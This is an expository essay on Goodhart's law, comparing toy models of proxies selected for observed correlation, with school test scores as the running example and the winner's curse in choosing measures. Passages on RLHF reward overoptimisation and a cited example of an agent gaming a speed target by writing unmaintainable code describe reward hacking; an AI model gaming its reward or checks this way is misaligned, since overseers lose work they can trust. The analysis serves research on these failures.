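# Proxies chosen for their observed correlation: what toy models of Goodhart's law leave out

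## Proxies, goals and the range in which they were compared

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that they cannot measure directly, or that is slow or expensive to measure. Exam results are a proxy for learning, and waiting times for the quality of a hospital. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that proxies tend to fail once people use them as targets. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have built many toy models of this failure, in which they increase a proxy and examine what happens to the goal. Most of these models start by specifying how the proxy relates to the goal. In practice, someone has to find the proxy first, and usually chooses it because it tracked the goal in past records.

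### Learning and the test score

Suppose a school authority wants its pupils to learn material well enough to still understand and use it ten years later. This kind of learning is the goal, V. The authority once measured V for a few dozen schools by tracing former pupils and examining each of them at length. It cannot do that every year for every school, so it needs a timely and inexpensive proxy, U. A test score is the obvious choice.

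No such score will match V exactly. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the practical reasons. A standardised test can include only a limited number of items, and people must make decisions before they know the long-run outcome. For example, a journal must decide whether to accept a study before knowing whether it will replicate. In practice, proxies therefore rely on correlations, heuristics and sampling.

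The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to +1. A scatter plot can show each school as a point, with its test score (U) on the horizontal axis and its pupils' learning (V) on the vertical axis. The regression line is the straight line that best fits these points. OpenStax's *Chapter Review* for its introductory statistics textbook defines the line's slope as the average change in V for each extra unit of U. When both quantities are measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation, or SD, is roughly the typical distance of a school from the average), the slope equals r. With r = 0.6, schools 1 SD above average on the test are on average 0.6 SD above average in learning, and the score accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in learning between schools.

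That r comes from the schools the authority happened to follow. Statisticians write rho for the true correlation, which unlimited data of the same kind would give. With a few dozen schools, r can be well above or below rho.

The observed range is the set of situations in which the authority recorded both score and learning before it began to push the score, together with how often each situation occurred. OpenStax warns against using a regression line for values outside the data, and illustrates the problem with a classroom exercise in which a line predicts final exam marks from third exam marks between 65 and 75. For a student with 90 on the third exam, the line predicts 261 on the final, which has a maximum of 200.

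A range in this sense includes the frequencies and circumstances of the observed cases as well as the two end-points. Frequencies matter because a correlation depends on how many schools of each kind went into it. Circumstances matter too. A score of 1.5 SD in a school that teaches well lies inside the observed range, but the same score in a school that drills old exam papers may lie outside it if no school in the record did that.

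### Choosing a measure, and choosing by it

The authority makes two choices that are easy to confuse, because both consist of ranking a list and taking the top. In the selection step, it chooses a measure. It computes the correlation of each candidate proxy (a reading test, a mathematics test, attendance, marks for coursework) with learning across the schools it followed, and adopts the one with the highest r. In the optimisation step, it uses that measure to choose outcomes, for example by expanding the schools with the highest scores or changing the teaching until scores rise.

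Both steps make the winner look better than it is, for different reasons. A measure can beat the other candidates because it happened to agree with learning in those particular schools, and data from more schools would correct that. A school can come top on the test because its pupils had a good day or the questions happened to suit them. More old data would not correct this, because the luck is in the new score. Even if the authority knew rho exactly, it would still overrate its top-scoring school by taking the score at face value.

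### Three ways to model optimisation

The simplest model of the optimisation step is a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who permits only states of the world in which the metric reaches some value c. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use a similar model but let the threshold rise without limit to represent ever harder optimisation. They then check whether proxy and goal still correlate among the remaining outcomes, and whether the average of the goal among them is still rising.

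A high test-score threshold can select schools with higher average learning even if score and learning are only weakly correlated among the schools selected. Suppose scores and learning both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), with a true correlation of 0.6. Schools more than 2 SD above average on the test will average about 1.4 SD above average in learning. Yet within that group the correlation between score and learning is only about 0.25, because the schools have nearly the same score and most of the differences in their learning come from other factors. As the threshold rises, the correlation tends to zero while average learning keeps increasing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign, and it shows that a collapsed correlation does not prove that optimisation has stopped helping.

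In a second model, best-of-n, the authority tries n textbooks in n similar schools and keeps the one with the highest score. Machine learning uses the same procedure. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing N outputs from a generative model, scoring them with a proxy reward model (a program that rates outputs in place of a human judge) and keeping the top one. Raising n increases the pressure, but with quickly diminishing returns. For a normal distribution, the best of 2 draws averages 0.56 SD above the mean, the best of 10 averages 1.54, and the best of 30 averages 2.04. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual formula for the KL distance, which measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the original distribution: log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 30, this is about 2.4.

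The third is climbing step by step. Each year the authority makes a small change to the timetable or the teaching, keeps it if scores go up, and starts the next year from there. The machine-learning counterpart is proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that improves a model's score through repeated small updates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes a version with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which is one way to stay close to the observed range.

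The choice among these models matters because only climbing changes the process that produces the outcomes. A threshold and a best-of-n draw both pick from outcomes that the existing process already produces, so they reach rare outcomes slowly. Climbing can arrive at schools that the old system would almost never have produced, and it can pass beyond the range of the records without anyone noticing.

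### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and they build on Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four kinds.

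- **Regressional.** Choosing schools for a high score also means choosing them for whatever lifts scores apart from learning, such as luck on the day. Pupils in the top-scoring schools will have learned more than average, but less than their scores suggest.
- **Extremal.** Schools with very high scores may be unlike any of the schools in which the authority compared scores with learning. They might be cramming schools, where the usual link between score and learning never held.
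- **Causal.** Score and learning went together in the records because good teaching raised both, so raising the score by some other route can leave learning where it was. If the authority simply marks more generously, scores go up and nobody has learned anything more.
- **Adversarial.** Head teachers have aims of their own, and once their jobs depend on the score they have reason to raise it in ways the authority never intended. They may keep weak pupils away on the day of the test, or correct the answer sheets afterwards.

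These kinds of failure often occur together, and the same act can be classified differently depending on who is optimising. When a teacher alters grades, the failure is causal if the teacher is the one optimising and adversarial if the teacher answers to someone else who is. Regressional and extremal failure require only selection among existing outcomes, whereas causal failure requires an intervention.

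Researchers still use the taxonomy, though not always in the same sense. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it as background. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the regressional kind as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure, and illustrates it with an agent that is told to make code fast and writes code nobody can maintain. In Garrabrant's sense, the regression line can stay the same and the top scorers will still do worse on the goal than their scores suggest. A correlation that degrades under pressure belongs with one of the other three kinds, and Garrabrant's sense is more useful for keeping the kinds apart.

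Schools are a useful test case because the United States runs two sets of tests side by side. States attach consequences to their own tests, while the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils with much less at stake. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable "test score inflation" in several states, meaning that gains on high-stakes exams outpaced gains on low-stakes ones. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 SD per two-year period on average, yet the correlation between the two trends, after correction for measurement error, was between 0.74 and 0.83. A target can evidently overstate progress and still track an independent check fairly well.

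It is harder to tell how much of that gap is due to Goodhart's law. NAEP is a proxy too, and reardon and colleagues list harmless explanations, such as differences in what the tests cover, alongside teaching to the test, strategic selection of students and cheating. In Texas, Jacob found that differences in skills and format between the exams could explain the extra improvement of fourth graders, but not the trend among eighth graders. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) provides some more direct evidence that teachers aim at the test. It reports that students did better on items covering the standards that had made up a larger share of earlier state tests.

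Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes spurious statistical regularities from those the law concerns, which are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. This distinction matters whenever someone chooses a proxy from data, because the proxy's good record may be due to luck, to those institutions, or to both.

### Twenty measures and thirty schools

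Suppose the authority has 20 candidate measures, and 30 schools for which it also knows V. It adopts the measure with the highest correlation with V, r = 0.6. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 SD above the mean, so the highest score in the record is about 2 SD above the mean. The authority then pushes the adopted measure until schools score 6 SD above the original mean, measured in the original SDs. The figure of 6 is deliberately extreme, so that most of the push takes place where there are no data.

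The regression line gives a gain in learning of 1.2 SD at the edge of the record and 3.6 SD at the end of the push. The second figure is doubtful for two reasons. First, the 0.6 is the best of 20 noisy estimates, and the best of several such estimates tends to overstate the truth (the winner's curse). Second, the authority has not compared the measure with learning in any school between 2 and 6 SD, so it is assuming that the line continues through that range. It also cannot reach 6 SD by selecting among existing schools, because under a normal distribution only about one school in a billion scores that high. It has to change its schools, which exposes it to causal and adversarial failure as well as extremal failure.

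A fixed-proxy model stipulates the relation between proxy and goal and has no selection step. It would replace most of this story with the assumption that U and V have a correlation of 0.6, and then optimise the proxy. It would leave out the 19 rejected measures, the 30 schools and, unless the modeller added a boundary by hand, the point at which the evidence stopped.

The way a measure was chosen may carry information about how it will behave beyond 2. A high r might reflect a sturdy connection with learning, which would make the adopted measure safer at 6 than a rejected one. It might also reflect some feature of those 30 schools that disappears once the authority begins to change them. One defence of the shortcut is that the damage happens at 6, where the world is the same however the measure came to be adopted, so selection explains some disappointment at the start but none of the later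 failure. That defence works only if selection carries no information about behaviour beyond 2, which is far from obvious. What does a model lose if it starts only after somebody has adopted the measure?

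## Toy models that assume how the proxy relates to the goal

A toy model's conclusions depend on how it assumes the proxy relates to the goal. The main models with a fixed proxy relate the two through random error, features that the proxy leaves out, causes that compete for the same resources, or an angle between two reward functions. A few others, including simulations by David Manheim, fit the proxy to data or pick it from a set of candidates.

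### Goal plus independent error

In the simplest model, the proxy U is the goal V plus an error E, so U = V + E. For schools, E is everything other than learning that affects a score. The modeller chooses a distribution for V and another for E, and usually assumes that they are independent, so knowing how much a school's pupils learn doesn't help predict its error. Optimisation means keeping only the outcomes with U above a threshold.

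The effect of selection then depends mostly on the tail of the error, or how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with returns on financial markets. The normal distribution is light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that, as the threshold rises, the average goal among the selected outcomes grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to what it was before any selection.

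The results differ because the most likely way to reach a very high score depends on how the error is distributed. If the error is normal, errors become much rarer as they get larger, so a very high score usually combines a lot of learning with a lot of luck. If the error is heavy-tailed, a huge error is hardly rarer than a slightly smaller one, so a school with a very high score is most likely an ordinary school with one enormous error.

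Suppose learning and error each follow a normal distribution with an SD of 1. Schools that score 10 or more then average slightly over 5 in learning. If the chance of the error exceeding a value e instead falls in proportion to 1/e³, average learning among schools that score at least t is about 3/t when t is high, which is 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.1 at a threshold of 30. These results apply to extreme scores, since with the normal error only about one school in a trillion would score 10 or more.

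Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the heavy-tailed outcome, in which the goal ends up no better achieved than at the start. Their main concern was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score well on a learned reward while penalising its KL distance from the original model. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward, however high, while the KL distance shrinks towards zero. It only has to produce extreme rewards slightly more often. If one output in 200 has a reward above 1,000, those outputs add at least 5 to the average, and the other 199 can stay as they were. The penalty keeps the model statistically close to the original but still allows some outputs for which the reward is inaccurate.

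In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model by examining how proxy and goal correlate among the top-scoring outcomes. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

The example of the weak law has a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails. If an exponential error exceeds some value, the expected excess is the same whatever that value is. Beyond a certain threshold, selecting harder on the proxy therefore doesn't change the average value of the goal. If the correlation between score and learning is 0.6, average learning rises from 0.5 to about 0.70 and stays there.

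The strong law appears when the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution like the 1/e³ example. A school with little learning needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error that is already large tends to exceed the threshold by more. Among the schools that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worst schools, and the correlation between score and learning becomes negative. Their average learning rises with the threshold, then falls back to the average for all schools.

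The same correlation can thus permit very different amounts of selection, depending on how the errors are distributed. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is to keep at least the top 14% of outcomes when the correlation is 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their approximate condition would allow selecting as few as about one outcome in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

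The 2024 and 2025 papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi, who added the benign case in the 2025 paper, use "strong" only for a goal that falls to its minimum and "weak" for one that stays below its maximum. The same power-law case is therefore strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one.

These models offer only a thin explanation of why people adopt a proxy. The assumed distributions imply a correlation between the proxy U and the goal, so someone with a large enough sample would find it and might adopt U for that reason. But the sample and the optimised outcomes come from the same distribution, so the models don't distinguish the situations in which people tested the proxy from those in which they use it. The correlation is also a poor guide to the outcome in these models, because the outcome depends on the far tail of the error, and a sample of 30 schools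 would reveal almost nothing about that tail.

### Errors that depend on the goal

These results depend heavily on the assumption that V and E are independent. Under that assumption, a school's chance of passing any threshold on U can only rise with its learning, so selecting on U can't push average learning below its starting level. Without independence, it could.

Kwa and colleagues give an example showing that the good result for light tails is fragile. Let V follow the standard normal distribution. Let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so that it averages zero at every level of V. If every school's score had the same noise, average learning among schools above the threshold would grow without limit as the threshold rises. With this proxy it does not, even though the proxy measures the best and worst schools exactly. At high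 thresholds, mediocre schools with large positive errors outnumber excellent schools, whose scores get no boost from error.

They state that average learning tends to 0 in this example, but the limit is 1. Almost every school above a high threshold comes from the noisy middle, and a school at V = 1 needs a smaller error to get there than a school at V = 0. As the threshold rises, this small difference makes the school at V = 1 far more likely to pass, so the schools that pass concentrate near the upper edge of the interval. Their average learning is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.77 at a threshold of 20. The main point still holds, because learning levels off at a modest value however hard one selects.

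Across all schools, the proxy with exact scores at the extremes has a correlation of about 0.52 with learning, compared with about 0.45 for the proxy with noise everywhere. An authority that chose between them by correlation would adopt the first, which is the one that stalls.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail at lower levels of the goal. Selecting harder on the proxy then favours outcomes that are increasingly bad for the goal, and the average value of the goal among the selected outcomes falls without limit. Checking the average and variance of the errors in the records would not reveal the problem.

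Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out two further cases without independence. In one, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. When the proxy is above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal, V, is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of goal and error and c is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Average V still grows without limit as m rises, and c affects only how fast. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, average V rises by about 0.67 per unit increase in m if c is zero, 0.78 if c is −0.3 and 0.62 if c is 0.3.

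The advantage of negative covariance in this comparison depends on holding the threshold fixed, which admits a different share of schools in each case. If the authority instead selects a fixed share of schools, the result depends on the overall correlation, which is 0.74 for c = −0.3 and 0.90 for c = 0.3, so positive covariance gives the better proxy.

The other case has an exponentially distributed goal, V, and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the average goal tends to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, although a lighter tail would be safer if the error and the goal were independent. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to an eighth with a lighter one.

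Some evidence suggests that real errors are not independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a language model, and found a roughly normal distribution, which has light tails. This suggests that the error is light-tailed too, and if such an error were independent of the goal, the goal would not decline. But earlier experiments with other reward models had found a decline. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and goal explains the discrepancy, though they allow that the earlier reward models may have had heavier tails.

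A reviewer of an early version of the independent-error model raised the more basic objection that the model leaves out the domain that motivated the proxy. People adopt a proxy because it approximates the goal well in some ordinary domain, and they worry about Goodhart's law because the proxy may behave differently in another. For example, a smile normally indicates a happy person. In a world with far more artificial smiling faces than people, smiles would be no evidence of happiness, and independent noise would be a poor description of the failure.

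Another reader asked the model's creators why they had not modelled worse outcomes. They replied that they had assumed independence because they wanted to study regressional failure. One of them thought extremal failure was the more important problem overall, but they were not trying to model it. This is a fair defence of the theorems, because it is useful to know that noise alone can cancel all the benefit of optimisation. But the creators also concede the reviewer's point, because a model that isolates regressional failure gives no basis for predicting what happens once optimisation leaves the observed range.

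El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closer to that situation in a small simulation. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The developers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that underestimates this drift. Across all the versions, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, which would persuade most people to adopt the measure. The version that does best on the goal scores 56,539 on it, while the version that does best on the measure scores 986 on the goal, less than 2% as much. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present it as compelling evidence about real systems.

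Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on these results to argue that the gap between what developers intend and what they optimise is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. They want a principled limit on optimising general-purpose AI because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems support the claim that a correlation is not enough to establish safety, but they do not show how common the bad cases are, because the results depend on tails and dependencies the modeller assumes. The view that strong failure is the plausible default therefore needs separate evidence about the world.

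### Features that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a proxy that omits part of the goal, rather than one that measures the goal with error. A state of the world consists of several attributes, which for a school might be reading, mathematics, curiosity and health. The goal increases with every attribute, while the proxy increases with some and doesn't depend on the rest. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a budget limits how much of all of them one can have at once.

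Their first theorem is that if optimisation of the proxy settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, one could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the optimisation could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. The goal is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As resources move towards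 revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. If the omitted attributes cannot drop below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Difficulty of measurement explains why the designers left out well-being, but not why they preferred engagement to diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that comes close to modelling how a proxy is selected. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the change in the goal per unit of budget spent on it. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes in the current state, and the optimiser does not waste resources, then raising the proxy raises the goal within some distance of that state. In the example, the sensitivities at the start are 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity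 and well-being, so a designer who had measured all four would have chosen the proxy that later fails. At 5, 5, 5 and 5 the sensitivities are equal and no longer give a reason to prefer revenue and engagement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people keep revising the proxy as the state changes. This works in the model, but it requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the goal. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

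The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can sink low enough. The condition concerns the states that the budget allows, ignoring the lower bounds. For every level of the goal, the set of these states in which the goal reaches that level must be compact, meaning closed and of limited extent. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that either exceeds the budget or is bad.

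Neth thinks that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm. Suppose we care about happiness x and beauty y, both at least zero, with the goal x + y and the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Compactness holds. If we start at x = 2 and y = 2 and maximise x alone, we end at x = 4.25 and y = 0, and the goal rises from 4 to 4.25. Because beauty could not fall below zero, we lost less beauty than we gained in happiness. The theorem only concerns what would happen if the lower bound were low enough.

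The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If the goal has a minimum, every state that the available resources allow is at or above it, and the set of those states is unbounded when the lower bounds are ignored, so it isn't compact. Yet a proxy can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth takes the same example and rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness now fails, but optimising x still leads to the same lopsided corner.

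Neth proposes two balance conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. It guarantees that maximising the proxy does not lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. It guarantees that fully optimising the proxy leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

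Whether optimisation improves on the status quo depends on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, Minimal Balance holds but Actual Balance does not. Optimisation raises the goal's value, though it ends 2.4 short of the best possible 6.64. From x = 3 and y = 3, where the goal's value is 6, both conditions hold, and optimisation lowers that value by 1.75.

Actual Balance may seem to assume the conclusion, because little remains to prove once we know that optimisation drives every omitted feature to its minimum and that this would be worse than the present. But it is useful because it turns a technical condition into a question one can ask about a particular school or company, such as whether we would be worse off than today with the best possible test scores and no curiosity. Neth also acknowledges that the results concern only the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins.

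Neth's distinction between subset and correlated proxies matters more for the question of adoption. A subset proxy, the kind the model describes, contains some of the features we care about. A correlated proxy may contain none of them. We care about x but measure y because we believe that the two go together. A test score is partly a correlated proxy, since nobody values the ticks on the answer sheet for their own sake. The basic model does not directly cover correlated proxies, although Neth extends the first theorem to them by relaxing its assumptions. Even then, the belief that x and y go together comes from outside the model.

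### A nail factory and a quarter of a disc

*Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay by John Wentworth, starts from the observation that noise of roughly constant size is usually not enough to make optimisation harmful, and that something in the structure of the world has to cause the harm. Wentworth uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that had to maximise the number of nails and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

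One toy model represents a nail factory as a network of causes. Inputs such as the number of machines and the shape of the moulds affect the number, size and strength of the nails, which together determine their economic value. The number of nails is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, because machines affect value only through that number. It is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails but also smaller ones. Optimising the proxy would be safe if every path from inputs to value passed through it, but usually some paths pass through other variables instead.

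This structure alone does not produce failure. If the factory begins with a random mould, its nails are as likely to be too big as too small, and a change that increases their number may well improve their size too. Wentworth argues that real organisations do not begin at random. They have already made the changes that improve something and worsen nothing, because everyone agrees to those at once. That leaves them at a Pareto optimum, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. From there, a push for more nails must make their size or strength worse. The push may still help overall for a while if the factory was making too few nails, but it will eventually do net harm if it continues.

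Of these models, the nail factory gives the most natural account of how people come to adopt a proxy. Wentworth writes that we notice that some variable in the middle of the network is highly predictive of good results, and so we optimise it. But he does not model the noticing, and it fits poorly with his claim about Pareto optima.

In a discussion of the essay, one reader proposed a simple version in which the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the possible points form an arc of a circle. Another objected that with only the arc, it is unclear why x would ever have seemed a good proxy, and suggested including the inside of the circle because "you still need the interior in order for the proxy to look good".

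If the record consists of points spread evenly over the quarter of a disc of radius 1 in which x and y are both positive, the correlation between x and the goal, x + y, is about 0.59, almost the same as in the example of the school authority. For a given x, y is spread evenly between 0 and √(1 − x²), so the average goal is x + ½√(1 − x²). This average rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to a peak of about 1.12 at x = 0.89, then falls to 1 at x = 1.

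Only about 4% of the points lie beyond the peak, so a record of 30 points would include about one of them on average, with a 29% chance of including none. The regression line through the whole disc has a slope of 0.70 and predicts a goal of 1.25 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. The damage is mild, since 1 is still better than the record's average of 0.85. But someone looking at the record would have a good reason to adopt x and would see hardly any sign of the decline.

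If the record comes only from the arc, with every angle equally likely, the correlation drops to about 0.20. The proxy then accounts for 4% of the variation in the goal, compared with 35% in the disc, so nobody looking for a strong predictor would choose it.

If every nail factory in the record were already at a Pareto optimum, the number of nails would probably predict value poorly, because more nails would mean worse ones. The number of nails looks like a good proxy only if the record also includes badly run factories, which make fewer and worse nails than they could. Managers would then learn from the badly run factories that more nails mean more value, and apply that lesson to the good ones. The same could happen with schools. Test scores and learning rise together across a mixture of chaotic and well-run schools, but in the well-run schools a higher score may mean less of something else.

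The disc also shows that optimisation can fail without starting at a Pareto optimum, though it must reach the boundary and continue along it. Suppose an optimiser always moves in the direction that increases x fastest. From x = 0.2 and y = 0.3, well inside the disc, it moves straight to the right until it hits the arc at x = 0.95, where the goal is 1.25. It then follows the arc down to x = 1, where the goal is 1. The goal has fallen from its peak but is still twice its starting value. From x = 0.3 and y = 0.9, near the arc, the goal rises from 1.2 to 1.41 and then falls to 1, which is a net loss. Starting closer to the boundary brings the decline sooner and makes a net loss more likely.

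### Pairs of reward functions

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found much the same geometry in a more general setting, Markov decision processes. These are standard models of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns points to what the agent does, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Their environments included small grids, trees and randomly generated worlds.

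In one study, researchers drew two reward functions at random in each environment, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and measured the true reward, which first rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

In the explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Inside the solid, optimisation moves the policy straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the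 true reward. The policy turns again at each new face, and the same thing can happen there. The quarter disc is a two-dimensional example, with a curved edge in place of flat faces and an angle of 45 degrees between x and x + y.

If policies spread out equally in every direction, the correlation between the two rewards would equal the cosine of the angle between them, so a correlation of 0.6 would mean an angle of about 53 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues found that failure is less likely when the angle is small. Their figure of 19.3% comes from proxies that the experimenters mixed to range from near copies of the true reward to functions almost unrelated to it. Nobody in the model rejected proxies that had performed poorly in the past, so the rate could be quite different among proxies that somebody has adopted for their good record.

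Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward falls. The designer supplies an upper bound on the angle, and optimisation stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled drops below a level that depends on that bound. A slow gain means that the policy is moving almost at right angles to the proxy, so a true reward within the permitted angle might already be falling. In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as any permitted true reward could be falling.

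In the quarter disc, if the designer knows the angle between proxy and goal, the rule stops a climb that starts higher on the arc at the best available point, x = y = 0.71, where the goal is 1.41. If the designer believes that the angle is at most 25 degrees, the climb continues to x = 0.91, and the goal falls to 1.33. If the designer believes that proxy and goal coincide, the climb continues to x = 1.

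The guarantee therefore depends on how good the bound is. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a designer could estimate the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. They warn that if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A designer who tried twenty proxies and kept the one with the smallest estimated angle is especially likely to set the bound too small.

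## The winner's curse in choosing among candidate proxies

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield claimed that oil companies were earning unexpectedly low returns on the offshore leases they won. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever buys it, but each bidder has to estimate that amount. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the company that made it tends to win the lease and overpay. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* describes an experiment in which the curse grew with uncertainty about the item's value and with the number of bidders.

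A school authority that adopts the measure with the highest correlation in its records is in much the same position, and that correlation is probably higher than the true one. The curse is worse when there are many candidate measures, and when the records cover few schools, because each correlation is more uncertain.

The optimizer's curse is the same effect in the choice of actions. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if a decision maker estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate, that action will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased. Suppose three actions are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with an SD of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen action's value by 0.85 on average. *The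 Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the gap at about 2 for 30 actions. The winner's curse affects the authority's choice of a measure, and the optimizer's curse affects its choice of a school or a textbook when it then uses that measure.

Regression to the mean is more general than either. If you measure many things twice with some noise, the extreme readings from the first round tend to be less extreme in the second. This happens at both ends, so the measure with the lowest correlation in one set of schools will usually have a higher correlation in the next. It causes a problem only when someone picks a measure for its extreme reading and takes that reading at face value.

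### Twenty equally good measures

Suppose that all 20 candidate measures have a true correlation of 0.30 with learning, and that the authority has records for 30 schools. To work out how good the best one will look, we need to know how far a sample correlation r can stray from rho. The statistician R. A. Fisher found a transformation that makes this easy:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

If score and learning are jointly normal, the error in z is close to normal, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n schools, whatever rho is. For 30 schools this is 1/√27, or 0.192.

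A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.310 on the transformed scale. If the authority had named one measure in advance, that measure's r would fall between −0.07 and 0.60 in 95% of samples and would be about right on average. But the authority picks the highest of 20, and the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 SD above the mean. The selected measure's z therefore averages 0.310 + 1.87 × 0.192 = 0.669, which corresponds to an r of about 0.58. The authority would believe that its new proxy accounts for 34% of the variation in learning between schools, when the true figure is 9%.

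With records for 300 schools, the standard error drops to 0.058 and the highest observed correlation is about 0.40. Adding candidates raises the highest observed correlation, but slowly. With 30 schools, it would be about 0.66 among 100 such measures and about 0.73 among 1,000. Even if all 20 measures had a true correlation of zero, the highest observed correlation with 30 schools would be about 0.34.

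These figures assume that the errors for different candidates are independent, but the errors of real candidates overlap. Two reading tests given to the same pupils, for example, will mostly be wrong about the same schools. If the errors for every pair of candidates had a correlation of 0.75, the winner among the 20 measures with a true correlation of 0.30 would have an observed correlation of about 0.45 instead of 0.58. A long list of similar candidates therefore inflates the winner's correlation less than an equally long list of independent ones.

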